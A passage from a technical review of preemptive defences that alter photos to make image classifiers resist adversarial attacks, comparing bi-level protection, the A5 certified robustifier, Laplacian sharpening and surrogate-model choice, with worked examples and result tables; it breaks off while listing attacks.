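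The certified results are the strongest evidence for the method because they don't depend on the choice of attack. Frosio and Kautz write that earlier iterative protection comes without certification. That is true of Moon and colleagues' results on ordinary classifiers, but not of their results on smoothed classifiers, where the smoothing provides a guarantee. The guarantee covers only images within the stated distance of the protected photo, so an attacker who recovered the original could get around it.

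### Many gradients and a single model

With 100 rounds of 20 attack steps and one update each, the algorithm computes 2,100 gradients per image. It must compute them in order, because each attack step starts where the last one ended and each round starts from the updated image. A faster processor shortens each step, but the steps for a single photo can't be split among several processors. A defender can process many photos at once, which helps more with an archive than with a single photo that a user is waiting to upload.

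The method also uses the same model as labelling classifier, surrogate and target. To protect a photo, the user's software therefore needs the service's classifier, including its weights, which few services are likely to share. If the service later replaces the classifier, the photo still has the protection computed for the old one. Liang and Pun add that a well-trained surrogate is specific to its task and may not exist for a new task.

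Using the target model to label the images causes a separate problem, because a robust target tends to be less accurate on ordinary images. In the l-infinity ImageNet test, the adversarially trained model misclassified about 44% of the photos before any attack, so the algorithm protected the wrong label for those photos.

Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a surrogate's labelling errors can carry over to other networks. XCiT-L12's clean accuracy fell from 92.8% to 91.5% when it was given images that Moon and colleagues' method had protected on a robust surrogate, as one would expect if the surrogate had mislabelled some images that XCiT-L12 originally got right. Wang and colleagues' own method takes the label from an accurate standard classifier and the gradients from a separate robust model.

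## Protection by a trained generator and by image sharpening

The bi-level algorithm computes 2,100 gradients for every photo. A5 (Adversarial Augmentation Against Adversarial Attacks), a framework by Frosio and Kautz, moves that work into training a small network, which can then protect any new image in a single pass. With A5, a defender can prove that some images are safe, but only for one particular classifier. Liang and Pun simply sharpen the photo, which needs no model. Sharpening offers no proof, but it helps ordinary classifiers against attackers who can't compute gradients on them.

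### Bounds on the classifier's scores

The bi-level method simulates an attack, whereas A5 uses bounds on the classifier's scores that hold for every image within the attacker's budget.

Interval bounds are the simplest. The software lets each number in the image take any value within ε of its original and works out the resulting range of every unit, layer by layer, up to the scores. A weighted sum is lowest when the inputs with positive weights are at the bottom of their ranges and those with negative weights are at the top. In the earlier two-number example, where the score is 2x₁ − x₂ and the attack budget is 0.1, the original input (0.2, 0.2) gives scores from −0.1 to 0.5, so an attack may succeed. The protected input (0.3, 0.1) gives scores from 0.2 to 0.8, so no attack within the budget can succeed.

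Interval bounds are exact for a single layer but usually too wide for a deep network. Suppose two units both output x and the next layer subtracts one from the other, so the result is always zero. If x lies between 0.1 and 0.3, interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2, because it treats the two units as if they varied independently. Linear bounds express each unit's limits as weighted sums of the original inputs, so the two copies of x cancel. They are often tighter, but computing them is impractical for large networks. Frosio and Kautz use CROWN-IBP, an existing method that combines interval and linear bounds.

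### From bounds to a worst-case loss

For each wrong class j, the margin is

mⱼ = (lower bound on the true class's score) − (upper bound on class j's score)

If every margin is positive, no attack within the budget can lift a wrong class above the true one. Frosio and Kautz convert the margins into probabilities and take the cross-entropy, which simplifies to

E = ln(1 + Σ e^(−mⱼ))

with the sum over the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores at least 3, and the two other classes score at most 1 and 2. The margins are 2 and 1, and E is about 0.41. If the last class could reach 4 instead, its margin would be −1 and E would rise to 1.35.

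E is an upper bound on the loss that the strongest attack would reach, whereas the bi-level method's simulated attack can underestimate that loss. If E is below 0.69, every margin is positive and the image is certified. An image with many small positive margins can also be certified at a higher E.

The software can compute the gradient of E with respect to the image, so a defender can lower E by changing pixels. Certified training lowers E by changing the classifier's weights. Frosio and Kautz start from classifiers trained this way.

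### Training the robustifier

The simplest variant, A5/O (for "offline"), optimises each image separately. It gives every number in the image an adjustable value z and changes that number by

δ = 2ε_D · (1/(1 + e^(−z)) − 0.5)

where ε_D is the defender's budget. However large z becomes, the change stays within the budget. A5/O needs the true label and a long optimisation for each image, so Frosio and Kautz use it to study what protection can achieve and don't propose it for practical use.

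A5/R replaces the optimisation with a network called the robustifier, which takes an image and outputs all the values of z at once. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the robustifier on a batch of training images and add the resulting changes.
2. Compute bounds on the classifier's scores for every image within the attack budget of each protected image.
3. Use the true labels to compute E, and average it over the batch.
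4. Adjust the robustifier's weights to lower the average, leaving the classifier alone.

Only the training loss uses the label, so the trained robustifier doesn't need one. Unlike the bi-level method, it doesn't need to run the classifier first either. The robustifier learned from true labels and can sometimes move a misclassified image towards the right class. Frosio and Kautz use small robustifiers, with two convolutional layers and about 1,100 weights for MNIST, and three convolutional layers and about 112,000 weights for CIFAR-10.

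A5/RC trains the robustifier and the classifier together. Training both from scratch is often unstable, so the procedure starts with a classifier that has already had some certified training and a robustifier already fitted to it. The result is sensitive to the learning rate. In one MNIST configuration, randomly shifting and rotating the training images also reduced certified error from 3.45% to 1.38%. The service has to install the new classifier, so A5/RC doesn't suit a user who controls only the upload.

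The last two variants change physical objects. A5/P redraws printed characters for a fixed classifier, and A5/PC redraws them while retraining the classifier. Each training step simulates a scan of the characters with random rotation, perspective distortion, noise, blur and colour changes, and computes E for attacks on the scan. Pixels may change all the way from black to white because the new shape doesn't have to match the old one exactly.

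The methods behind the earlier certified results for these characters also changed accuracy on unattacked scans. A standard classifier misread 0.89% of these scans, and certified training raised this to 3.85%. Redrawing the characters lowered the error rate to 3.08%, while redrawing and retraining together lowered it to 0.73%, recovering the accuracy lost through certified training. The task was easy in one respect, because the classifier only had to recognise the same 62 shapes.

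### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate applies to one protected image and one classifier with fixed weights. It guarantees that no change within the attack budget, measured from the protected image, can produce a wrong answer. This holds for any attack algorithm, even if the attacker knows both networks. As with smoothed classifiers, the certificate doesn't cover attacks whose budget is measured from the original image. Retraining the classifier requires computing the bounds again.

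Training lowers the average of E, so it can't guarantee that any particular new photo will be certifiable. The defender has to check each photo with the classifier. Without the true label, this check can show only that the predicted class won't change, and that class may be wrong.

Frosio and Kautz write that they don't know whether their protection carries over to other classifiers. They also tested only l-infinity budgets.

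### Dependence on the classifier's own training

The MNIST experiments show how much A5 relies on the classifier. The table gives the certified error, in per cent, for attacks of size 0.3 and a defence budget of 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Each column is a classifier given certified training against attacks of the stated size, where 0 means ordinary training.

| Protection | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
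|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 9.98 | 7.68 |
| A5/O, true label known | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3.40 | 4.81 |
| A5/R, classifier fixed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.99 | 2.88 |
| A5/RC, classifier retrained | 88.66 | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.59 | 1.90 |

The certified errors, like the AutoAttack results, show that a fixed classifier has to be trained for attacks at least as large as the real ones. Most of the images behind the 100% figures really are vulnerable, so loose bounds alone don't explain those figures. AutoAttack still fooled the classifier trained for 0.2 on 93.36% of the digits that A5/R had protected.

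The 9.98% starting figure, from classifiers Frosio and Kautz trained themselves, is somewhat high. The original CROWN-IBP paper reported 7.02% for the same setting. A5/R's 1.99% is a large improvement on either figure.

A5/R also beats A5/O here, even though A5/O knows the label, so optimising each image separately must be missing better solutions. On CIFAR-10, Frosio and Kautz found that A5/O changes many pixels by much less than the permitted amount, whereas the robustifier tends to use the full amount, which may explain the difference.

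Retraining removed most of the dependence on the starting classifier. The classifier trained for attacks of 0.1 went from no certified images to 98.62% certified, and only the standard classifier still failed. The choice of variant made less difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where certified error for attacks of 0.1 fell from 22.92% to 15.75% with A5/R and 15.53% with A5/RC.

### CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

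CIFAR-10 is harder. The next table gives certified error in per cent for attacks of 8/255, the same size the protection was computed for. Each column is a different budget for the defender.

| Variant | 0 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/O | 67.11 | 59.58 | 55.38 | 50.94 |
| A5/R | 67.11 | 61.93 | 59.67 | 57.43 |
| A5/RC | 70.63 | 59.49 | 44.22 | 45.55 |

When attacker and defender have equal budgets, A5/R lowers the certified error by about five points. The improvements Frosio and Kautz highlight, 19 points in ordinary error and 24 in certified error, come from an A5/RC run with a defence budget of 32/255, four times the attacker's. That run reached an ordinary error of 35.26% and a certified error of 42.76%. They also found that preparing for attacks much larger than the real ones raises the ordinary error, because the method then searches for safe regions too wide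 to exist.

A defender who wants certificates has to use a classifier that current bounds can handle, which greatly reduces accuracy. The fixed CIFAR-10 classifier has a clean accuracy of 45.40%. Under AutoAttack, with both budgets at 8/255, A5/R leaves it with an accuracy of 38.62%. Moon and colleagues reached 81.70% under the same budgets with an adversarially trained classifier and no certificate. Much of the gap comes from the classifiers themselves, since Moon and colleagues' classifier started with a clean accuracy of 86.72%.

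On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class reduced version of ImageNet, Frosio and Kautz used a classifier trained for attacks of only 1/255 and allowed the defence perturbations of up to 16/255. Certified error was 84.80% without protection, 78.54% with A5/RC and 25.08% with A5/O. A5/O also cut the same classifier's ordinary error from 75.33% to 18.14%. It had the true labels, and the researchers observed class-specific patterns in its perturbations, so it was probably adding features of the correct class to the image, much as an unadversarial patch does. A user's software can't do that reliably for an unlabelled photo.

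The A5/RC result is the relevant one for practical use. The loss was still falling when training stopped after three days, so more training might improve the result. But Frosio and Kautz think the classifier's behaviour is too irregular for a small robustifier to find a general protective signal, and they regard large datasets as an unsolved problem.

### A5 on an unseen classifier

Wang and colleagues tested A5 on WideResNet-94-16, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model that they treated as unseen. With both budgets at 8/255, the model's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 74.0% without protection to 73.7% with A5. Clean accuracy fell from 93.9% to 93.3%, and accuracy under an l2 attack fell from 70.4% to 70.2%. Wang and colleagues' own method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 74.0% to 86.3%.

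Wang and colleagues attribute A5's failure to the small budget and describe the method as a defence for physical objects. That explanation doesn't fit very well. A5/R works on digital images, and with the same two budgets it lowered the AutoAttack error of its own CIFAR-10 classifier from 66.34% to 61.38%, a modest gain where Wang and colleagues found none. The change of classifier is a more likely cause, because a robustifier learns whatever lowers the bounds of the classifier it was trained with.

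The test fairly represents a user who doesn't know which model will receive the photo. A5 offers that user no visible benefit, but Wang and colleagues' method does. It isn't a fair test of A5 in its intended setting, where a manufacturer knows the classifier and trains a robustifier for it.

A better comparison would train A5 on WideResNet-94-16 itself, but this may not be feasible because the network has 356 million weights and bounds tend to loosen as networks grow. One could also use Wang and colleagues' method to protect images for A5's certified classifier. The certified errors would then show whether a method that never computes bounds can still move images to points where the classifier's predictions can be certified.

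### Sharpening with one filter

Frosio and Kautz noticed that their protected digits had stronger contrast and crisper edges than the originals. On CIFAR-10, the robustifier mainly raised contrast and colour saturation. Liang and Pun took such observations as a hint that an ordinary sharpening filter might provide some of the benefit. They also cite their earlier work on image attackability, in which images with stronger texture were harder to attack.

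Their method is

xᵣ = x + α · (K ∗ x)

K is the Laplacian filter, which measures how much each pixel differs from its surroundings by multiplying the pixel by 8 and subtracting its eight neighbours. The number α sets the strength of the sharpening. The whole operation is a single 3-by-3 convolution with a centre weight of 1 + 8α and eight surrounding weights of −α, and a basic processor can run it almost instantly.

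At a vertical edge between pixels of 0.5 and pixels of 0.4, a pixel just on the bright side has three darker neighbours, so the filter's response is 0.3. With α = 0.10, that pixel rises to 0.53, while its counterpart on the dark side falls to 0.37. The step across the edge grows from 0.10 to 0.16. In a uniform patch of sky, the response is zero and the pixels do not change.

The change in this example is about 8/255, and an edge twice as strong would change by twice as much. Sharpening therefore has no fixed l-infinity budget, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of a method limited to 8/255. Liang and Pun limit the visible change instead, and describe the effect at α = 0.25 as nearly imperceptible.

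### Why sharpening might help

Liang and Pun attribute the effect to how classifiers use texture. Earlier studies found that both convolutional networks and transformers rely on it heavily. An image with stronger texture should therefore be easier to classify and lie further from the decision boundary, so an attacker would need a larger perturbation to push it across.

Since networks of different designs share this reliance, sharpening should move the image away from the decision boundary in many of them, so the defender doesn't need to know which one is the target. Liang and Pun also cite research showing that adversarial perturbations lie mostly in the middle and high spatial frequencies, which are associated with texture.

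The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because the experiments measure how well classifiers withstand attacks, not how far images lie from the decision boundary. The explanation also implies that sharpened images should be easier to classify without an attack, but average accuracy on them falls slightly.

### Results against transferred attacks

Liang and Pun used images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and 18 standard classifiers, both convolutional networks and transformers. The attacker computed each perturbation on ResNet-50 or the transformer ViT-B/16, then applied it to the other 17 models. The six attack methods were recent, and several were designed to transfer well. Each took ten steps, with l-infinity budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 measured from the sharpened image.

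With α = 0.25 and an attack budget of 10/255, sharpening raised accuracy by an average of 14.0% under these untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer. Liang and Pun also report a strong defence against ensemble attacks, which compute one perturbation on several networks at once. They used two groups of three networks, one of convolutional networks and one of transformers.

In targeted attacks, the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Liang and Pun ran these attacks for 200 steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and chose eight target models to which they transfer well. Sharpening also lowered the average success rate of these attacks.

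An attack called MA, computed on ResNet-50 with a budget of 10/255, reduced the average accuracy of the other 17 models to 41.3%. Sharpening at α = 0.15 raised this to 56.0%, but the attack still caused errors on many photos.

These gains depend on the attacker not having the target's gradients. A perturbation computed on ResNet-50 exploits that network's weaknesses, and the target shares only some of them. Many attacked images therefore end up close to the target's decision boundary, on one side or the other, so a slightly better starting position can determine whether the target classifies them correctly. An attacker with the target's gradients would start from the sharpened photo and search for whatever weakness remained, which is why preemptive protection barely helps standard models against such attacks.

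Sharpening is therefore a reasonable choice for photos sent to a service that keeps its classifier private, but a poor one if the service uses a model whose weights anyone can download. The reported figures also apply only to an attacker who takes the sharpened photo for the original and doesn't try to undo a well-known filter.

Liang and Pun found that sharpening also made four adversarially trained models even more robust to the transferred attacks.

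### Accuracy, compression and other tasks

Average accuracy on unattacked images was 95.0% without sharpening, 94.8% at α = 0.10 and 93.4% at α = 0.25, but results differed between models. Liang and Pun report the following accuracies, in per cent, for five of the 18 models.

| Model | No sharpening | α = 0.10 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 95.1 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| RegNet-X | 93.3 | 93.1 | 89.6 |
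| ResNet-50 | 95.7 | 94.9 | 92.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 95.6 |
| Swin Transformer-B | 94.9 | 95.3 | 95.5 |

The three convolutional networks lose between 3.3 and 4.0 points at the stronger setting, while the two transformers lose at most half a point. Liang and Pun attribute the losses to stronger sharpening making photos look less like the training data. A defender who doesn't know the target should probably stay near 0.10, and one who knows it is a transformer can try a stronger setting.

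Services often compress the photos they receive, which could remove the protection along with fine detail. Liang and Pun applied JPEG compression at quality 70 and 40 to adversarial examples made from sharpened images. Compression affected the results slightly, but sharpened images still did better than unsharpened ones.

Sharpening helped less on tasks other than classification. For object detection on the COCO dataset, the attacker computed perturbations on one detector, YOLOv8, and applied them to six others. Sharpening at α = 0.25 raised the six detectors' average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and labelling objects, from 21.5 to 26.0. For semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene, sharpening raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 35.9% to 37.8% under one attack and from 37.8% to 39.5% under another. Liang and Pun attribute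 the smaller gains to the attacks, which transferred less well than those in the classification tests and so left less damage for sharpening to prevent.

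## Choosing the surrogate, and whether protection transfers across architectures

Sharpening needs no surrogate, but a defender who computes the protection from gradients has to choose one, along with a labelling classifier, often without seeing the target. Most published evidence on how to choose them comes from Wang and colleagues, whose method takes one forward step and then one backward step on the surrogate.

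### A second linear model

In the earlier two-number example, the model's score was 2x₁ − x₂, and the protection moved the input from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.1). Suppose a second model, with score 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.45, receives the protected input. This model also classifies the original input correctly, but its score rises with x₂, whereas the first model's falls. An attack that changes each number by at most 0.1 can lower either score by up to 0.3.

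| Input | First model | First model, attacked | Second model | Second model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.2, 0.2) | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Protected on the first model (0.3, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Protected on both models (0.3, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The protection computed on the first model adds 0.3 to that model's score but only 0.1 to the second model's, because raising x₁ adds 0.2 to the second score and lowering x₂ subtracts 0.1. The attack still succeeds on the second model, although the protected input starts with a slightly higher score than the original.

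### Gradient alignment

The cosine of the angle between two gradients measures how closely their directions agree. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The two linear models have gradients (2, −1) and (2, 1), so the cosine is 3/5, or 0.6, and the angle is about 53 degrees.

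If the defender moves the image a small, fixed l2 distance in the best direction for the surrogate, the target's loss falls by about the fraction of the best possible drop given by the cosine between the two models' gradients. The best possible drop is what the defender would get by using the target's own gradient. With a cosine of 0.6, about 60% of the benefit transfers.

Under an l-infinity budget, the defender uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so the share can differ from the cosine. In the table it is one third, because the step moves x₂ as far as x₁ even though x₂ matters less. A real image has thousands of entries, and if the entries of the two gradients behave roughly like correlated normal variables, the share averages out to the cosine again.

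### Checking Lemma 1

Wang and colleagues formalise the argument as Lemma 1, which states that if the gradients of surrogate and target share a "vulnerable subspace", a protective perturbation computed on the surrogate also protects the target. Their proof follows, with θ as the angle between the two gradients.

1. Project the surrogate's gradient onto the target's. If cos θ is positive, the projection is not zero, and the line along it is the shared subspace.
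2. Compute an adversarial perturbation δ on the surrogate, and split it into a part along that line and a part perpendicular to it.
3. Reverse the part along the line and multiply it by a number τ between 0 and 1, to keep it within the budget. This is the protective perturbation.
4. Multiply the protective perturbation by the target's gradient g to estimate the change in the target's loss.

They arrive at a change of

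−τ · ‖δ‖ · ‖g‖ · cos²θ

and conclude that the strength of the defence grows with the square of the cosine. The square appears to be a mistake. The part of δ along the line has length ‖δ‖ cos θ, which accounts for one cosine. This part is already parallel to g, so multiplying the two only requires multiplying their lengths. The proof puts in another cos θ at that point, as if there were still an angle between them. Without it, the change is

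−τ · ‖δ‖ · ‖g‖ · cos θ

The linear models confirm this. Moving the input an l2 distance of 0.1 in the first model's best direction raises the second model's score by 0.134. The largest possible increase from a move of that length is 0.224, so the share is 0.6, not the 0.36 that the squared formula predicts. The actual method reverses all of δ, not just the projected part, but the estimate is the same because the perpendicular part has no first-order effect on the target.

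The lemma's main point still holds after the correction, but the corrected formula predicts that mediocre surrogates work better, compared with good ones, than the squared formula does. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.21 should achieve about 43% of the effect of one with a cosine of 0.49, whereas the squared formula gives 18%.

The "shared subspace" is a weak condition. Any two models whose cosine is above zero have one, however small the cosine, and it is always the line along the target's own gradient. A defender therefore can't use the lemma to judge whether a surrogate is good enough. That depends on the size of the cosine, which the defender has to measure.

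The lemma also shows only that the target's loss should fall, which doesn't guarantee robustness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue only that low-loss regions tend to be more robust. Their bound also contains a term that grows with the square of the perturbation's length. For larger perturbations, this term can cancel the reduction in loss if the gradients are poorly aligned.

### What the surrogates had in common

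To test the idea, Wang and colleagues compared five surrogates for one target, the robust transformer XCiT-L12. The two standard surrogates had gradient similarities of 0.005 and 0.012 with the target, while the robust surrogates had similarities between 0.21 and 0.49.

For comparison, two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of around ±0.018. A standard surrogate's gradient is therefore about as useful for defending XCiT-L12 as a random direction. The best robust surrogate's gradient was still about 61 degrees from the target's, so even a good surrogate is only a rough guide.

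The effect on accuracy under PGD, with both budgets at 8/255, is just as clear. The table gives XCiT-L12's accuracy in per cent for three of the surrogates.

| Surrogate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 92.8 | 60.2 |
| PreActResNet-18 (robust) | 95.3 | 78.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (standard) | 92.6 | 61.2 |
| ResNet-56 (standard) | 92.8 | 61.0 |

The standard surrogates add a point or less. (The appendix to the paper puts the robust accuracy from such surrogates at 0%, which doesn't match these results.)

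Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the networks learn. Standard models often rely on brittle patterns that mean nothing to a person and differ from one network to the next. Adversarial training pushes a network towards features that also look meaningful to people, such as shapes, and different robust networks tend to learn the same ones. In their pictures, the perturbations computed on different robust models look alike.

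They also report that the target's loss was about 0.2 higher on images where the protection failed than on images where it succeeded, and they attribute the failures to poor alignment. The higher loss is weak evidence for this, because an image that is hard for the target to classify for any other reason would also have a high loss and be easy to attack. Comparing the cosine itself between successes and failures would be a more direct test.

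A surrogate doesn't have to be large. PreActResNet-18, with 11 million parameters, aligned with the target as well as a network with 356 million. Wang and colleagues found no clear link between a surrogate's size, architecture or own robustness and the protection it gives, and they say there is no principled way to choose one except by trying candidates. But they tested only three robust surrogates and one target, too few to show much more than the gap between robust and standard models.

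Work on a different defence also suggests that the choice of surrogate matters. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) deals with model stealing, in which someone trains a copy of a service's model on its answers. The defender slightly alters those answers to spoil the copy's training, and computes the alterations on a surrogate because the thief's network is unknown. The paper measures transfer by how far the alterations turn the thief's gradient in the intended direction. Surrogates that transferred better made the defence much more effective, and the alterations still worked when the thief used a different architecture.

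### Trying candidates out

A defender who can't see the target model can still run a useful trial of candidate surrogates. The candidates should be robust models that recognise the same classes as the target, and at least one should be a small network. The defender also needs several other robust models, of different architectures, to stand in for the target.

The defender can quickly rule out useless surrogates by measuring the cosine between each candidate's gradients and each stand-in's, which takes only one gradient per image from each model. The defender can then use each remaining candidate to protect a few hundred images and attack them with each stand-in's gradients. A surrogate that does fairly well on every stand-in is a safer choice than one that does very well on most but fails on one. The defender should report results from models that weren't used to choose the surrogate, because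 picking the best of several candidates makes the winner look better than it is.

A defender can also combine several surrogates. The average of the two linear models' gradients is (2, 0), so following it raises x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged. The last row of the first table shows that the input at (0.3, 0.2) survives the attack on both models, but its safety margin on the first model falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

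With deep networks, a simple average across models may work for some and neglect others. Zheng, Wang and Guo (2026) describe this problem in deepfake disruption, where one perturbation has to make several image generators fail. The optimisation favoured the generators that were easy to disrupt and neglected the resistant ones, and rescaling the gradients by a fixed rule did not fix this. They instead adjust the weight given to each model during the optimisation, according to its current loss. A preemptive defence has the opposite aim, but a defender who uses several surrogates should still check the loss on each one separately.

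### Ten unseen targets

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest test of transfer, attacking ten adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack. Average robust accuracy was 61.0% without protection, 73.1% with Moon and colleagues' bi-level method and 78.3% with Wang and colleagues' method.

The gains in percentage points vary with the target's starting accuracy, so the share of failures that the protection removed is also a useful measure. The table, which gives robust accuracy in per cent, adds WideResNet-94-16 and, from the first version of the paper, the ImageNet transformer Swin-L.

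| Target | No protection | Protected | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten CIFAR-10 models | 61.0 | 78.3 | 44 |
| Transformer among the ten | 57.9 | 76.2 | 43 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 74.0 | 86.3 | 47 |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 67.0 | 77.1 | 31 |

On CIFAR-10, the protection removed a little under half of the failures in each case. The transformer is the most interesting target because the surrogate, PreActResNet-18, is a convolutional network. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels through small filters, whereas transformers relate distant parts of an image directly. The protection worked about as well on the transformer as on the average target, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on a shared architecture.

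Moon and colleagues designed the bi-level method for a single known model, yet it gained 12.1 points on unseen targets, compared with 17.3 for the newer method. Much of the transfer therefore seems to come from using a robust surrogate, and less from the particular sequence of steps.

All ten targets are robust models, so the result doesn't cover the standard classifiers that many services run. The ten models also sort the same small images into the same ten classes. Models with different architectures may be less independent than they look if they learned from much the same photos under similar adversarial training. A robust model that a service had trained on its own photos, for its own tags, would be a harder test.

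There is less evidence on larger images, since the ImageNet test has one main target, Swin-L. The surrogate was a robust ConvNeXt, which is a convolutional network, while Swin-L is a transformer, so the protection again transferred between types of architecture. But it removed a smaller share of the failures, and with a single target, we can't tell whether this is due to the dataset, the surrogate or Swin-L itself.

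### Face recognition

Face recognition would be a good test of transfer outside these standard datasets. A face recognition system often compares people it never saw in training, so there may be no fixed list of classes to take a label from.

In *Defense Against Adversarial Faces at the Source*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose SGSD, a preemptive method that strengthens face images with hidden disturbances. BBPD, by Mi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), is meant to stop face-swapping models. In a table comparing preemptive defences, Wang and colleagues mark both methods as failing on unseen models. The table is not enough reason to dismiss either method, because its marks are not measurements, and Mi, Jiang and colleagues call their strategy "generalizable" in their paper's title.

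*NullSwap* raises the same concern about face swapping, criticising earlier protections because their training had to include the generators they were meant to disrupt. It instead conceals the identity in the source photo to stop face-swapping models it has never seen from copying it. Such a method is meant to make a model fail, so its results don't show whether a recognition system would keep giving the right answer.

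Results on attacks suggest that architecture could matter more for faces. *FACESEC* evaluated five face recognition systems and found that an attacker without access to the target gained significantly more from knowing its architecture than from knowing its training data. If protection transfers as attacks do, someone protecting face photos should first look for a surrogate with the target's architecture. Wang and colleagues found no such pattern on CIFAR-10, possibly because adversarial training makes the gradients of different architectures more alike.

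### The labelling classifier

The surrogate determines how the image is changed to support the class assigned by the labelling classifier. The labelling classifier doesn't have to be robust, because it labels the photo before any attacker can alter it and its gradients aren't used, so the defender can choose the most accurate one available. Wang and colleagues use a standard ResNeXt for CIFAR-10 and a transformer called DeiT Base for ImageNet.

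This choice explains why protection raised the ten targets' average clean accuracy from 90.3% to 94.2%, whereas most defences reduce clean accuracy. The targets themselves had not changed. When the more accurate labelling classifier recognises a photo that a target would get wrong, protection adds evidence for the right class to the photo, and the target may then get it right.

Results for individual targets fit this explanation. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

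| Target | No protection | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT-L12 (robust) | 92.8 | 95.3 |
| WideResNet-94-16 (robust) | 93.9 | 95.9 |
| ResNet-56 (standard) | 94.3 | 95.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (standard) | 94.8 | 95.7 |

These models started two points apart and ended within 0.6 points of each other, as one would expect if the protection drew them all towards the same labels. It also moves the standard models towards those labels, even though it hardly helps them under attack. One possible reason is that the effect depends on the length of the target's gradient as well as on the cosine. A very sensitive network can respond to a poorly aligned change, but it responds even more strongly to an attack computed on its own gradient.

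An experiment in the first version of the paper separates the choice of labelling classifier from the other choices. The target's clean accuracy before protection was 93.5%.

| Labelling classifier | Surrogate | Algorithm | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-level method's model | Bi-level method's model | Bi-level | 91.9 |
| Bi-level method's model | PreActResNet-18 | Bi-level | 91.2 |
| Bi-level method's model | PreActResNet-18 | Wang and colleagues | 91.3 |
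| ResNeXt | PreActResNet-18 | Wang and colleagues | 95.5 |

Changing the surrogate or the algorithm moved clean accuracy by less than a point, but changing the labelling classifier raised it by 4.2 points, from below the accuracy without protection to above it.

The first three rows also show what happens to mislabelled images. Wang and colleagues deliberately allowed some wrong labels in these runs to test whether accuracy would recover once they removed the protection. It recovered to between 93.1% and 93.4%. The target model had classified many of these photos correctly until the protection made it misclassify them, even with no attacker involved.

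An average gain can hide cases where protection turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The rise from 90.3% to 94.2% means 39 more correct answers per thousand photos. Protection might have corrected 39 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 60 and spoiled 21. A test of a preemptive defence should count the two groups separately, on photos whose true labels are known. It should also compare the protected accuracy with the labelling classifier's, since a protected target that does no better than that classifier has only reproduced its answers.

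Better labels also raise robust accuracy, because a photo protected towards the wrong class counts as a failure whether or not anyone attacks it. On the robust target RaWideResNet-70-16, Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from the bi-level method's 80.1% to 85.6%, and clean accuracy from about 92% to 95.3%. If the bi-level method had started from that higher clean accuracy and lost the same proportion of correct answers to the attack, its robust accuracy would have been about 83%. By this rough estimate, better labels account for about half of the 5.5-point improvement.

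They do not account for most of the benefit of protection. Under AutoAttack, the ten targets kept an average of 68% of their correct answers without protection and 83% with it, and the protected targets also had more correct answers before the attack.

Wang and colleagues found that using true labels improves the defence further, but they consider this impractical because someone would have to label every photo by hand. This may be less of a problem for a single upload, since the user usually knows what the photo shows and could confirm a suggested label. For a large archive, the software could set aside photos when the labelling classifier has low confidence or predicts a different label from the surrogate. A person could check those photos, or the defender could leave them unprotected, which would at least avoid reinforcing a wrong label.

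## Testing against attacks the defence was not built for

Wang and colleagues say their defence needs no prior knowledge of the attack. This is true of how they compute it, because the algorithm simulates a simple gradient attack on the surrogate, whatever attack the finished image later faces. But every attack in their tests makes a small digital change, limited in l-infinity or l2. The tests therefore cover "unseen" attack algorithms but not unfamiliar kinds of change, such as a sticker or a rotation, which may also worry a defender.

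### What a larger margin guarantees

An image's margin is its distance from the nearest image that the target misclassifies. If the margin is larger than the attacker's budget in the same norm, every attack within that budget fails, whatever algorithm it uses, because the target classifies every image that close correctly. A defence that enlarges the margin should therefore help against algorithms its designer never considered.

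The guarantee is much weaker when the norm changes. The l2 distance between two images is never smaller than their l-infinity distance, so an l-infinity margin of 8/255 guarantees an l2 margin of 8/255, or about 0.03, far below the usual l2 budget of 0.5. Conversely, an l2 margin of 0.5 guarantees an l-infinity margin of 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255.

In the earlier two-number example, with score 2x₁ − x₂, protection multiplied both margins by 2.5, raising the l-infinity margin from 0.07 to 0.17 and the l2 margin from 0.09 to 0.22. The two margins always grow together in a linear model but may not in a deep network, so a defender has to test other norms separately.

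The argument doesn't cover changes that are large in both norms. Suppose the attacker swaps the two numbers, much as mirroring a photo swaps its pixels. The original input (0.2, 0.2) stays the same, and the model still gets it right. The protected input (0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.1, 0.3), which scores −0.1, so the model gets it wrong. The protection has created a weakness that the original input didn't have. Developers usually include mirrored photos in training, so mirroring is unlikely to fool a real classifier, but other large changes might.

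### Five attacks with one budget

Wang and colleagues' broadest set of attacks is on the robust model WideResNet-94-16. Besides AutoAttack, they used four attacks that work in different ways:

- CW, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is a gradient attack. It works on the gap between the true class's score and the highest wrong score.
- Square is query-based, meaning that it learns from the target's answers. It alters random squares of the image and keeps the changes that weaken the true class.
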